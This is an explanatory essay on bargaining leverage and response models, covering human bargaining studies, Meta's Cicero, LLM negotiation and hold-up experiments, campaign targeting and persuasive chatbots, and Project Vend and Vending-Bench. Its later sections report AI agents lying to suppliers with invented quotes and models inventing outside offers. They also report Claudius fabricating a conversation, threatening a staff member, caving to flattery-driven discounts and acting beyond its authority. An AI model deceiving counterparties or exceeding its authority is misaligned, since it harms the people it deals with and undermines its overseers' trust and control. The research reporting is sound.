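Na and colleagues explained these choices with a model in which people estimate how much their decision will change the next offer, and use this estimate to look ahead. Looking two steps ahead, a person adds the value of the current choice to 0.8 times the value of the next offer and 0.64 times the value of the one after, assuming she would accept both. Suppose she is offered $5 and doesn't care about fairness. If she thinks accepting lowers the next offer by $2 and rejecting raises it by $2, accepting is worth 5 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.64 × 1 = 8.04 and rejecting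 is worth 0 + 0.8 × 7 + 0.64 × 5 = 8.80, so she should reject. If she thinks her decisions have no effect, accepting is worth 12.20 and rejecting only 7.20. The full model also accounts for people's dislike of offers below what they have come to expect.

Models in which participants planned ahead fit their choices better than a model in which they considered only the current round. Planning beyond two steps improved the fit little, so Na and colleagues selected the two-step model, which correctly predicted 84% of choices when participants had influence. In the inspection game, influence learning only corrected a forecast of the employer's next move. In Na and colleagues' task, people gave up money in one round to get better offers later, which is a more deliberate use of leverage.

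Participants also believed in influence they didn't have. By the model's estimate, they expected each decision to change the next offer by $1.33 when they had influence and by $0.98 when they had none. Afterwards, they rated their control on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 65.9 for the team they could influence and 43.7 for the team they couldn't. In the online study, the average for the team they couldn't influence was only 25.6, perhaps because the instructions stressed that participants might or might not have influence. A person's local response model can therefore be wrong. Some participants may have turned down money in the hope of better offers, even though their refusals couldn't affect the offers.

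Participants who expected more influence got higher offers from the team that responded to rejections (correlation 0.78). But Na and colleagues estimated expected influence from the same rejections that raised the offers, so it would probably have been correlated with the offers even if people weren't planning ahead. Another 27 participants knew they were playing against a computer. They made similar choices, and the two-step model again fit best, so people evidently don't need to imagine a human opponent to plan this way.

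*Aberrant neural computation of social controllability in nicotine-dependent humans* (Gu, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) compared smokers with non-smokers in the version with influence. In both groups, looking ahead again explained choices better than model-free learning did. The 17 smokers in the laboratory seemed to plan as far ahead as the 25 non-smokers, but they expected an influence of only $0.35 per decision, compared with $1.40 for the non-smokers. Their offers averaged $4.50, compared with $5.98. Both differences were smaller in a larger online sample. People who plan equally far ahead can apparently still bargain worse because they underestimate their leverage.

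### Cicero's plans and promises

In the board game Diplomacy, negotiators can do more than accept or reject an offer. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territories called supply centers. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then all submit their orders at once. They can promise to support each other's attacks, but they don't have to keep their promises.

In 2022 researchers at the technology company Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it connects a language model to a separate planning system. The planner predicts what the other players will do, based on the board and their messages. It assumes that each player chooses a strategy π to maximize

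u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here u(π) is that player's expected payoff from strategy π, given what the others do. τ is what a human in the same position would probably do after the same conversation, and D measures how far π departs from τ. λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Cicero thus predicts that others will act partly out of habit and partly in their own interest, so it can discount a promise that a player would gain by breaking.

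Cicero then chooses the orders that do best against these predictions, while staying reasonably consistent with its earlier messages. From the moves that the player it is talking to is likely to make, it also picks the one that would help Cicero most. The language model turns this pair of planned moves into a message, such as a request for support in an attack. Cicero plans again after each message it sends or receives.

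In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees on condition that France pulls back its fleet, Cicero withdraws the fleet, predicting an 85% chance that England will retreat. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts that England will attack about 90% of the time, and attacks first. If England demands that France also leave two territories, Cicero keeps its armies there because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

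Before sending a message, Cicero also predicts how all the players would act after reading it and discards messages that would hurt its position. This is a local response model of the effects of Cicero's own words, and it can cover messages that Cicero has never sent before. Cicero's designers built the model in, so we don't have to infer it from behavior. It wasn't very accurate, though. When experts compared messages that passed this filter with messages that failed, they preferred the passing message in 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

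Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the players' average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of moves in the current turn and didn't model how its messages might affect its relationships with other players later in the game. Cicero could therefore predict whether a request would get it support that turn, but it couldn't weigh the value of a reputation for keeping promises or punishing betrayal.

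The league results don't show how much of Cicero's success came from negotiation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) measured its influence on others separately from its tactics. In 24 new games, people entered their planned orders before negotiating, so the researchers could see when someone adopted a suggestion that wasn't in their original plan. Cicero won 20 of the games, but its suggestions persuaded people only 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people.

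The researchers also ran 180 games in which only copies of Cicero played, and only some of the copies could send messages. The most useful form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centers to a player's result, which was within the margin of error, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero evidently gained little from talking to copies of itself, though this doesn't show that talking is useless against people.

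These players knew that a program was taking part and became good at recognizing it, which complicates the comparison of persuasion rates because they may have ignored good suggestions that came from Cicero. They marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies but only 45 of those to other people, although they sent Cicero only a little over twice as many messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge. If so, its failure to model long-term relationships reduced its leverage, because its opponents had less to fear from deceiving it. Cicero still won most of the games, so an agent can succeed even in a game about negotiation with much less influence over others than good human players have.

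### Language models with unequal bargaining power

Language models can negotiate without a separate planner. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested four small OpenAI models by having each bargain against a copy of itself over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. In an earlier experiment with the same limits, people typically settled at $230,000. Two of the models typically settled at $225,000, the seller's minimum.

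The researchers then rewrote the instructions to change the balance of power. A strong seller had a property in high demand and was in no hurry. A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from. A weak buyer had young children, no other leads and a spouse who wanted to move at once. Most models hardly used this information. When they also had details about the house and the neighborhood, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak. The median price for o4-mini was $226,300 with a strong seller and $235,000 with a strong buyer, so each side did worse when it had the advantage.

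These results don't clearly show that the models failed to understand leverage. Shah and colleagues described the alternatives in words but left both price limits unchanged. If the limits already include what each side could get elsewhere, Nash's formula gives $230,000 in every scenario. Time pressure should still matter, as in Rubinstein's game, but a description of an impatient spouse isn't enough to calculate by how much. The instructions for strong and weak buyers also named $225,000 as a target price, which may explain why so many buyers opened there. The human results came only from the neutral version, so we don't know how people would have used the same advantages.

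The models did claim advantages they didn't have. Shah and colleagues found that, in the neutral version, o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for people. A model that does this probably represents in some way that a better alternative impresses the other side, even if it doesn't use a real one well.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 negotiations in which a seller and a buyer had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew the true demand for the product. The instructions gave the agents the profit formulas and the exact rate at which each side lost value through delay.

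Perhaps the most basic use of an outside option is to refuse a deal worse than no deal. The weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, middling models in 0.6% and the strongest in none. The agents' announced patience had by far the largest effect on how they divided the gains, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced. Agents evidently respond to bargaining power when the instructions express it as a number. However, the most profitable level of patience to give an agent varied with its role and the model, so patience wasn't always an advantage.

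A firm can also tell its agent to bargain as if the firm were more patient than it is. This is a commitment of the kind Schelling described, because the other side then has to deal with a negotiator whose incentives differ from the firm's. The agent doesn't need to understand why this works as long as the firm does.

Other differences had little to do with leverage. When each model bargained against a copy of itself under the same instructions, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. More capable models also didn't always get better terms. Alibaba's strongest model was the weakest seller against the other companies' best models. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), by contrast, a stronger model used its position well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 when it proposed the split to the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, a lopsided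 result. These results suggest that an agent's habits, as well as its grasp of the situation, can decide who gains.

### When one side has already paid

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang et al., October 2026) tests whether agents foresee a loss of bargaining power. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product to one buyer. This raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but the adapted product is worth nothing to anyone else. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer $1,000, and the seller is better off accepting it than getting nothing. A seller who foresees this won't adapt the product, and the two lose a possible joint gain of $4,000. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

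A contract can solve this problem by giving the buyer an option to buy at $15,000 and ruling out any other sale. The buyer will use the option only if the seller has adapted the product, and each side then earns $7,000. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and make a lower offer, the seller has no more protection than without a contract. The buyer can then expect $9,000 or $10,000 from an unadapted product, so the buyer benefits from not being bound, while the seller gets almost nothing.

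Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play the game under different contracts and compared the models with people in a 2011 experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz. The table shows how often the seller adapted the product.

| Contract | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| None; the buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Sale at $15,000 in every case | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at $15,000, no other sale possible | 90.9% | 100% |
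| Option at $15,000, but the buyer may offer less | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents' choices exactly matched the theory for self-interested players. Sellers also stated what revenue they expected with and without adapting. When the buyer could name its own price, sellers expected to gain between nothing and $290 on average from adapting. Yao and colleagues checked this by telling separate buyer agents that the seller had already adapted, and none offered more than $1,000. The sellers had correctly predicted the response to a move they never made, which is one of the signs of a local response model described in the first section. They had no earlier rounds, so they couldn't have learned to do this by trial and error.

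To test whether the agents had simply recalled the hold-up problem from a textbook, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the option even for an unadapted product, and adapting would only cost the seller money. A seller who had just learned that options protect investments would still adapt, but none of the 48 sellers in this version did. In the original game, removing the instruction to maximize profit didn't change the agents' choices. The agents seem to have worked out the buyer's incentives from the rules, though Yao and colleagues leave open how.

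The same predictions might be wrong for a human buyer. People invested more under the flexible option, which suggests that many sellers expected the buyer to give the agreed price some weight. An agent that always expects the lowest possible offer could miss profitable deals with people who would have paid fairly.

In another part of the study, the agent was a buyer who chose how much to invest, and a simple pricing program played the seller. When the program set the price, it took nearly all the value, so the agent's best choice was to invest nothing. When the agent set the price, the program accepted any offer of $500 or more, so investing was profitable. Opus and Sol made the best investment in all 768 decisions.

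Two smaller models usually made the correct choice not to invest when the program set the price, but they did much worse when they could set it themselves. Out of a possible $137,000 on average, GPT-5.6 Luna lost $88,900, mostly by naming prices far above what the program would have accepted. When the researchers told the models how the program would react, Luna's loss fell to $37,200 and Claude Haiku 5.5's fell from $31,800 to $5,100. The rules already gave enough information to work out that reaction, so the models lost money largely because they failed to predict it. This is unusually direct evidence that negotiating competently can depend partly on predicting the other side's response.

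The agents in these experiments took their bargaining power as given. None could pay to worsen the other side's alternatives, although this can be worthwhile under Nash's formula. A test could offer an agent the chance to cut its counterpart's outside option from $20 to zero before they divide $100. If the two will settle by Nash's formula, the cut would raise the agent's share by $10. An agent that understands the value of this leverage should therefore pay $5 for the cut, unless it has some other reason not to harm its counterpart, but should refuse to pay $15.

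## A campaign trying to win votes

An election campaign deals with thousands of voters, speaks to most of them no more than once, and never sees how any of them votes, whereas a negotiator can watch how the other side answers each offer. The campaign still has to decide whom to contact and what to tell them, and it may also publish forecasts that voters react to.

### Predicting a vote and changing one

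Suppose a campaign has enough volunteers to visit 1,000 voters, and it can choose among three groups of that size.

| Group of 1,000 | Support without a visit | Support after a visit | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Second | 50% | 51% | 10 |
| Third | 30% | 34% | 40 |

Campaigns often give each voter a support score, an estimate of the chance that the voter will back their candidate. Even perfectly accurate scores could mislead a manager about where to send volunteers. A manager who looks for undecided people in the middle of the scale will pick the second group and gain 10 votes. The third group would yield 40, although two-thirds of the people the volunteers meet there will still not support the candidate. A manager who judged the volunteers by how many of the people they visited voted for the candidate would send them to the first group and take credit for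 900 votes the campaign already had.

A support score predicts a voter's support without conditioning on whether the campaign visits. The effect of a visit is the campaign's power over the voter in Dahl's sense, and for a typical voter in the third group it is 0.04.

### Uplift modeling

*Uplift modeling* is a way of estimating these effects from an experiment. The campaign randomly chooses which voters to visit. If volunteers chose, they would tend to pick friendly streets, and the people they visited would look more supportive whatever the visits did. Later, pollsters who don't mention the visits ask both the visited and unvisited voters whom they support.

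An analyst then fits two statistical models, one to the voters who got a visit and one to those who didn't. Each predicts support from what the campaign knows about a person, such as age, party registration and neighborhood. If *z* stands for these facts, the estimated uplift is

uplift(*z*) = P(support | visit, *z*) − P(support | no visit, *z*)

The campaign ranks everyone on its list by this number and starts visiting from the top. To check the ranking, the analyst can set aside some of the experiment's data and use it to test whether visits had a larger effect on voters near the top.

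Nobody can observe the same voter both with and without a visit, so an "individual" effect is an average over people who look alike in the data. The 40 votes in the third group might be 40 people won and none lost, or 90 won and 50 driven away. In the second case, a campaign that could tell these voters apart would gain 90 votes, but the experiment measures only the net gain.

Small effects are also hard to measure. If the campaign visited a random half of the third group, chance would typically throw its estimate off by about three points, so it could hardly tell the true effect of four points from zero. Measuring a one-point effect with the same relative precision would take about 16 times as many voters.

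An uplift model is a local response model, though it usually covers only two moves, contact and no contact. It also leaves out the rival campaign, which may ignore an experiment on 1,000 voters but respond to a larger round of visits with visits of its own. The volunteers who canvass from the list don't need to know how it was made.

### How much contact changes votes

A campaign may have little leverage to model when it tries to persuade voters in American general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. They also ran nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots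 can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising slightly higher, at less than one percentage point.

If contact affected nobody, the campaign would gain nothing by choosing whom to contact and would have no use for a response model. But an average effect of zero can also hide groups that respond in opposite directions, or a few responsive groups among many that don't respond. Tailoring messages to particular groups, known as microtargeting, helps only if people respond differently to the same message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers have disputed whether they do. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but did affect some subgroups.

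Subgroup findings like this need follow-up tests, because an analyst who checks 20 groups will probably find an apparent effect in one of them even if no real effect exists. In a summary for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing organization Working America ran experiments early in the race, found groups of persuadable voters, and confirmed in follow-up studies that these voters remained persuadable until Election Day. In one state, targeting based on the experiments gained 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition.

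### When a forecast changes the result

A support score that stays inside the campaign doesn't affect the voters it describes, but a published forecast can. Suppose some voters like to back a winner, and a forecast *x* of the candidate's vote share produces an actual share of

0.36 + 0.4*x*

If a pollster forecasts 50%, the candidate gets 56%. If the pollster anticipates this and publishes 56%, the candidate gets 58.4%. Only a forecast of 60% comes true, which we find by solving *x* = 0.36 + 0.4*x*.

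In a 1954 paper on election predictions, Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can be correct even if voters react to it, contrary to what some people had argued. Such a forecast always exists as long as the result changes smoothly with the forecast. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so the error must be zero somewhere in that range. This holds whether voters flock to the leader, the *bandwagon effect*, or rally to the side that is behind, the *underdog effect*. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, a more recent survey experiment, found that people became more likely to vote for a party when they learned that it was gaining in the polls, and found no sign of an underdog effect.

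In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues generalized the problem under the name *performative prediction*. It arises, for example, when a bank charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a default, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of good prediction. A *performatively stable* prediction is the best one for the outcomes it brings about, so the predictor has no reason to revise it. A *performatively optimal* prediction has the lowest error of all possible predictions, once we count the effect each would have on the outcomes.

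A pollster can reach a stable forecast without knowing how voters react. If the pollster first publishes 50% and then always publishes the previous election's result, the next forecasts are 56%, 58.4% and 59.4%, and they approach 60%. This works because a one-point change in the forecast moves the result by less than a point. The two Cournot firms reached their equilibrium in much the same way.

The optimal forecast can be different. Suppose the pollster gives every voter the same probability *x* of supporting the candidate and pays a penalty for each voter equal to the squared error, counting a vote for the candidate as 1 and any other vote as 0. If a share *p* of voters support the candidate, the average penalty is

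(*p* − *x*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term is the penalty that remains even when the forecast is right, because voters differ from one another. At the stable forecast of 60%, the first term is zero and the total is 0.24. If the pollster publishes 80% instead, the candidate gets 68%, and the penalty is 0.0144 + 0.2176 = 0.232. This forecast is 12 points off but scores better, because publishing it pushes voters toward one candidate and makes them easier to predict. To find it, the pollster has to know how voters react or try several forecasts and compare the penalties. A predictor rewarded only for accuracy can therefore have a reason to use its leverage over the people it predicts.

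A campaign with its own polling firm would have a more obvious reason to publish a high forecast. In this example, a forecast of 30% gives the candidate 48% of the vote, and a forecast of 40% gives 52%. Any forecast above 35% wins the election, as long as voters keep believing the firm.

### Conversations with persuasive chatbots

Uplift modeling helps a campaign decide whom to address but not which arguments to use. A language model can write new arguments for each person, and in 2025 and 2026 several research groups measured how much these arguments persuade people.

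In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model for nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of their training moved ratings by 8.6 and 11.8 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained.

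The instructions mattered too. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two strategies that relied more on the individual listener did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. In one, the model drew out the person's views before arguing, and in the other, it matched its case to the person's moral values.

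The researchers also tested personalization directly, in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that included this information and personal details such as age, education and party. They also used the same information to help choose among possible replies. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customized messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

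In an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, described by Vargiu and Nai, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by about two to three points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of this effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved more than those who already supported the candidate. The effects reached double digits in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. They were also larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, at about ten points according to the online magazine Brewminate. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers had told the model to tailor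 its arguments to each person's stated preferences, so these figures combine the effect of tailoring with that of everything else it said.

Chatbots also did better than campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted a minute at most, so the difference may partly reflect how long people spent on the subject. The instruction to supply information slightly increased the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but reduced that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points. In the second experiment, every chatbot tailored its argument to the participant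 by opposing their position, but the researchers didn't compare tailored arguments with untailored ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made a harder comparison, matching AI against people with experience and strong incentives. In 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 people talked to a human or an AI without being told which. The AI moved opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary participants and by 5.6 more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. It also beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind.

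The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers restricted it to messages about as long and as slow as theirs. The AI normally wrote 294 words at a time with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. The researchers instructed all the models in this contest to supply information and did not vary how much information the models had about the listener, so the experiment does not estimate the effect of personalization.

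In a follow-up, usually ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that held these conversations a year before an election would keep little of what it had gained.

A campaign also needs its supporters to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight. The most effective strategy let the model choose among all the others as the conversation went on. It added 23.7 points,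 against 21.2 for the best single strategy, so any benefit from adapting to the listener was modest here as well.

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but signatures came mainly from those who had. This complicates the choice among the three groups of voters. If many people in the first of these groups might stay home on Election Day, visits could win votes there without changing anyone's mind. The campaign has to estimate how contact affects voting itself, because the people whose opinions change most may not be the right ones to visit.

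### Did the chatbots model their listeners?

A chatbot can win people over without predicting how any one of them will respond, if it produces text that persuades most people. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. In the contest with human experts, the researchers told the models to supply information because that had worked best on average in earlier experiments, so some of the knowledge about listeners was in the instructions. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinions. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation when restricted to human length and speed, and about 37 when unrestricted. It didn't need to know anything about the listener to make that many.

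Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't determine why messages with more claims tend to be more persuasive. Perhaps a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular listener finds convincing. If so, making many claims compensates for not knowing the listener. Someone who knew which claim would convince a person could make only that one.

The small gains from personalization support the same conclusion, but the models may still have adapted to their listeners. The experiments measured the value of extra facts about a person, and a model without those facts could still adapt to what the person wrote during the conversation. In the 2025 study, talking with a model shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from one. That might reflect adaptation, or just the greater amount of material in a conversation.

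One system in that study predicted responses explicitly. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to estimate from the dialogue so far how much a participant's opinion would change. Another model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open-source models, enough to bring a small one to the level of the older GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for models that large companies had already trained extensively.

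The predictor is a local response model, because it compares the expected reactions to replies that the system hasn't sent. But it may capture only how people react in general. The replies it selected contained about 1.15 more claims per conversation. By comparing instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.3 points per claim, so the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The rest could come from matching the reply to the person, or from other qualities that appeal to nearly everyone. To find out, researchers could have the predictor score replies using the transcript of a different listener on the same issue. If the gain remained, the predictor would be relying on a model of the average listener.

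These experiments therefore show that ordinary chatbots behave responsively, meaning that training and instructions had fitted their output to how people react. They do not show whether the chatbots also represented those reactions, which the successful pricing programs did not do. If a campaign used an uplift model to decide whom such chatbots talked to, the whole system would contain a local response model even if the chatbots had none.

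The case for a response model is stronger for an AI that ran the whole campaign, because it would have to choose whom to contact, and choosing by support score can select the wrong people. It would need estimates of the effects of contact, or a way to get them by experiment. But it could still treat votes as a number to increase, without representing what the candidate could do in office.

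## An AI agent running a shop

An AI system that runs a shop sees its sales every evening and can change its prices the next morning. It therefore has many more chances to learn by trial and error than one that runs a campaign, which might wait months to learn whether it had won. But the system running the shop also has to deal with suppliers and rivals who bargain, make promises and sometimes lie, and yesterday's sales are a poor guide to what they will do.

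### What pricing requires

Suppose a shop is the only place nearby to buy a certain drink. Each can costs the shop *c*, and the shop sells *q* cans a week at price *p*. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which *q* falls when the shop raises *p* by 1%.

If the shop raises its price by a small amount Δ, it earns Δ more on each can it still sells, or about Δ × *q* in all. The price has risen by the fraction Δ/*p*, so the shop loses ε × (Δ/*p*) × *q* sales, and each of them would have earned it *p* − *c*. At the best price, the gain equals the loss:

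Δ × *q* = ε × (Δ/*p*) × *q* × (*p* − *c*)

This simplifies to *p* = ε × (*p* − *c*), or

*p* = *c*ε/(ε − 1)

With a cost of $1, a sensitivity of 3 gives a price of $1.50 and a sensitivity of 2 gives $2. The formula works only if the sensitivity is greater than 1. Otherwise, the shop would always gain by charging more.

The only fact about the buyers in the formula is ε, which measures how much their purchases change when the shop changes its price. For setting the price, ε therefore sums up the shop's leverage over them. The shop profits from a low ε, which usually means that buyers have poor alternatives.

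A shop can also find the most profitable price without knowing ε. Suppose it sells 1,000/*p*³ cans a week, which makes the sensitivity 3 at every price. It earns $146 a week at $1.40, $148 at $1.50 and $146 at $1.60, so an owner who tried all three would keep $1.50. In a real shop, the weather would hide such small differences, but choosing the wrong one of these prices would cost the owner only about $2 a week.

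The sensitivity can also reflect a rival's reactions. Suppose a second shop opens next door, and the first shop's sensitivity is 3 if the neighbor's price stays the same. If the neighbor quickly matches every change, customers have less reason to switch, and the sensitivity might be only 2. The best price is then $2 instead of $1.50. The shop could find this price by experimenting, as the baker did, without knowing that it had a neighbor.

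### Project Vend

The pricing rule assumes that customers see a price and either pay it or leave. In Project Vend, a test run in early 2025, customers could also argue with the seller. The AI company Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI agents, to put its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, kept notes and chatted with customers, almost all of them Anthropic employees. Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

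Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and it let others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When metal cubes became popular in the office, it priced them without checking what they cost, and selling them at a loss caused the largest fall in the shop's value.

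Some of the mistakes were about how customers would respond to a price. Claudius charged $3 for a Coke Zero beside a staff refrigerator that offered it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. When another customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. For the shop in the earlier example, which charges $1.50 and faces a sensitivity of 3, this discount would more than double sales but reduce weekly profit from $148 to $88. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius answered, "You make an excellent point!" It announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days. Its sensible answer about pricing therefore didn't show that it would use that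 knowledge when setting prices.

The employees had little leverage to justify these concessions. A customer who didn't get a discount could refuse to buy, but the shop lost nothing by missing the sale of a cube below cost. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, Claudius may have known it could refuse and agreed anyway. Claudius also overestimated its own position. It invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services." Its email tool couldn't send real messages, so it had no such options.

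Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and more shops in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It also had a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

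The manager may not deserve much credit. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic considers requiring Claudius to follow procedures, such as researching costs and delivery times before quoting a price, one of the most effective changes. That research supplies *c* in the pricing formula and prevents sales below cost, but it doesn't require Claudius to predict how customers will react. The customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals. Because so much changed at once, the better results don't show that the newer models understood leverage better.

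Claudius still misjudged who had authority over it. During a vote to choose the manager's name, an employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir, and Claudius believed it. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir was the chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage.

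Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* then tested two agents in their newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the business started with $1,000 and was ruined after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

### A simulated year of business

Project Vend grew out of a simulation called *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025). *Vending-Bench* tested how well language models could run a vending machine business, partly because many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require the AI to acquire capital. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. In those runs, models forgot orders, misread delivery schedules, or went off on long tangents from which they rarely recovered.

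In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and tries to have as much money as possible after one simulated year. The agent searches for suppliers, orders by email, stocks its machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and even the honest ones bargain. Suppliers can also go out of business, and customers demand refunds.

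Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the latest results, each an average of six runs.

| Model | Final balance | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Yes |

The order of the last three is uncertain, because the margin of error for Opus 5 alone is about $2,100. But the highest earner never lied, so a model can do very well at this task without deceiving its suppliers. The table doesn't show that honesty raises earnings, since the models differ in many other ways.

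### False quotes and refused refunds

A buyer that falsely claims to have a cheaper supplier overstates its outside option. Andon Labs counts such a claim as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up. This excludes ordinary memory errors, which are common.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested from the first supplier and not gotten. The second supplier matched the false quote, saving the agent 35 cents a can. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged "for months", though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to lower its price from $2.55 to $2.45,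 then told another supplier that the wholesaler already charged $2.45.

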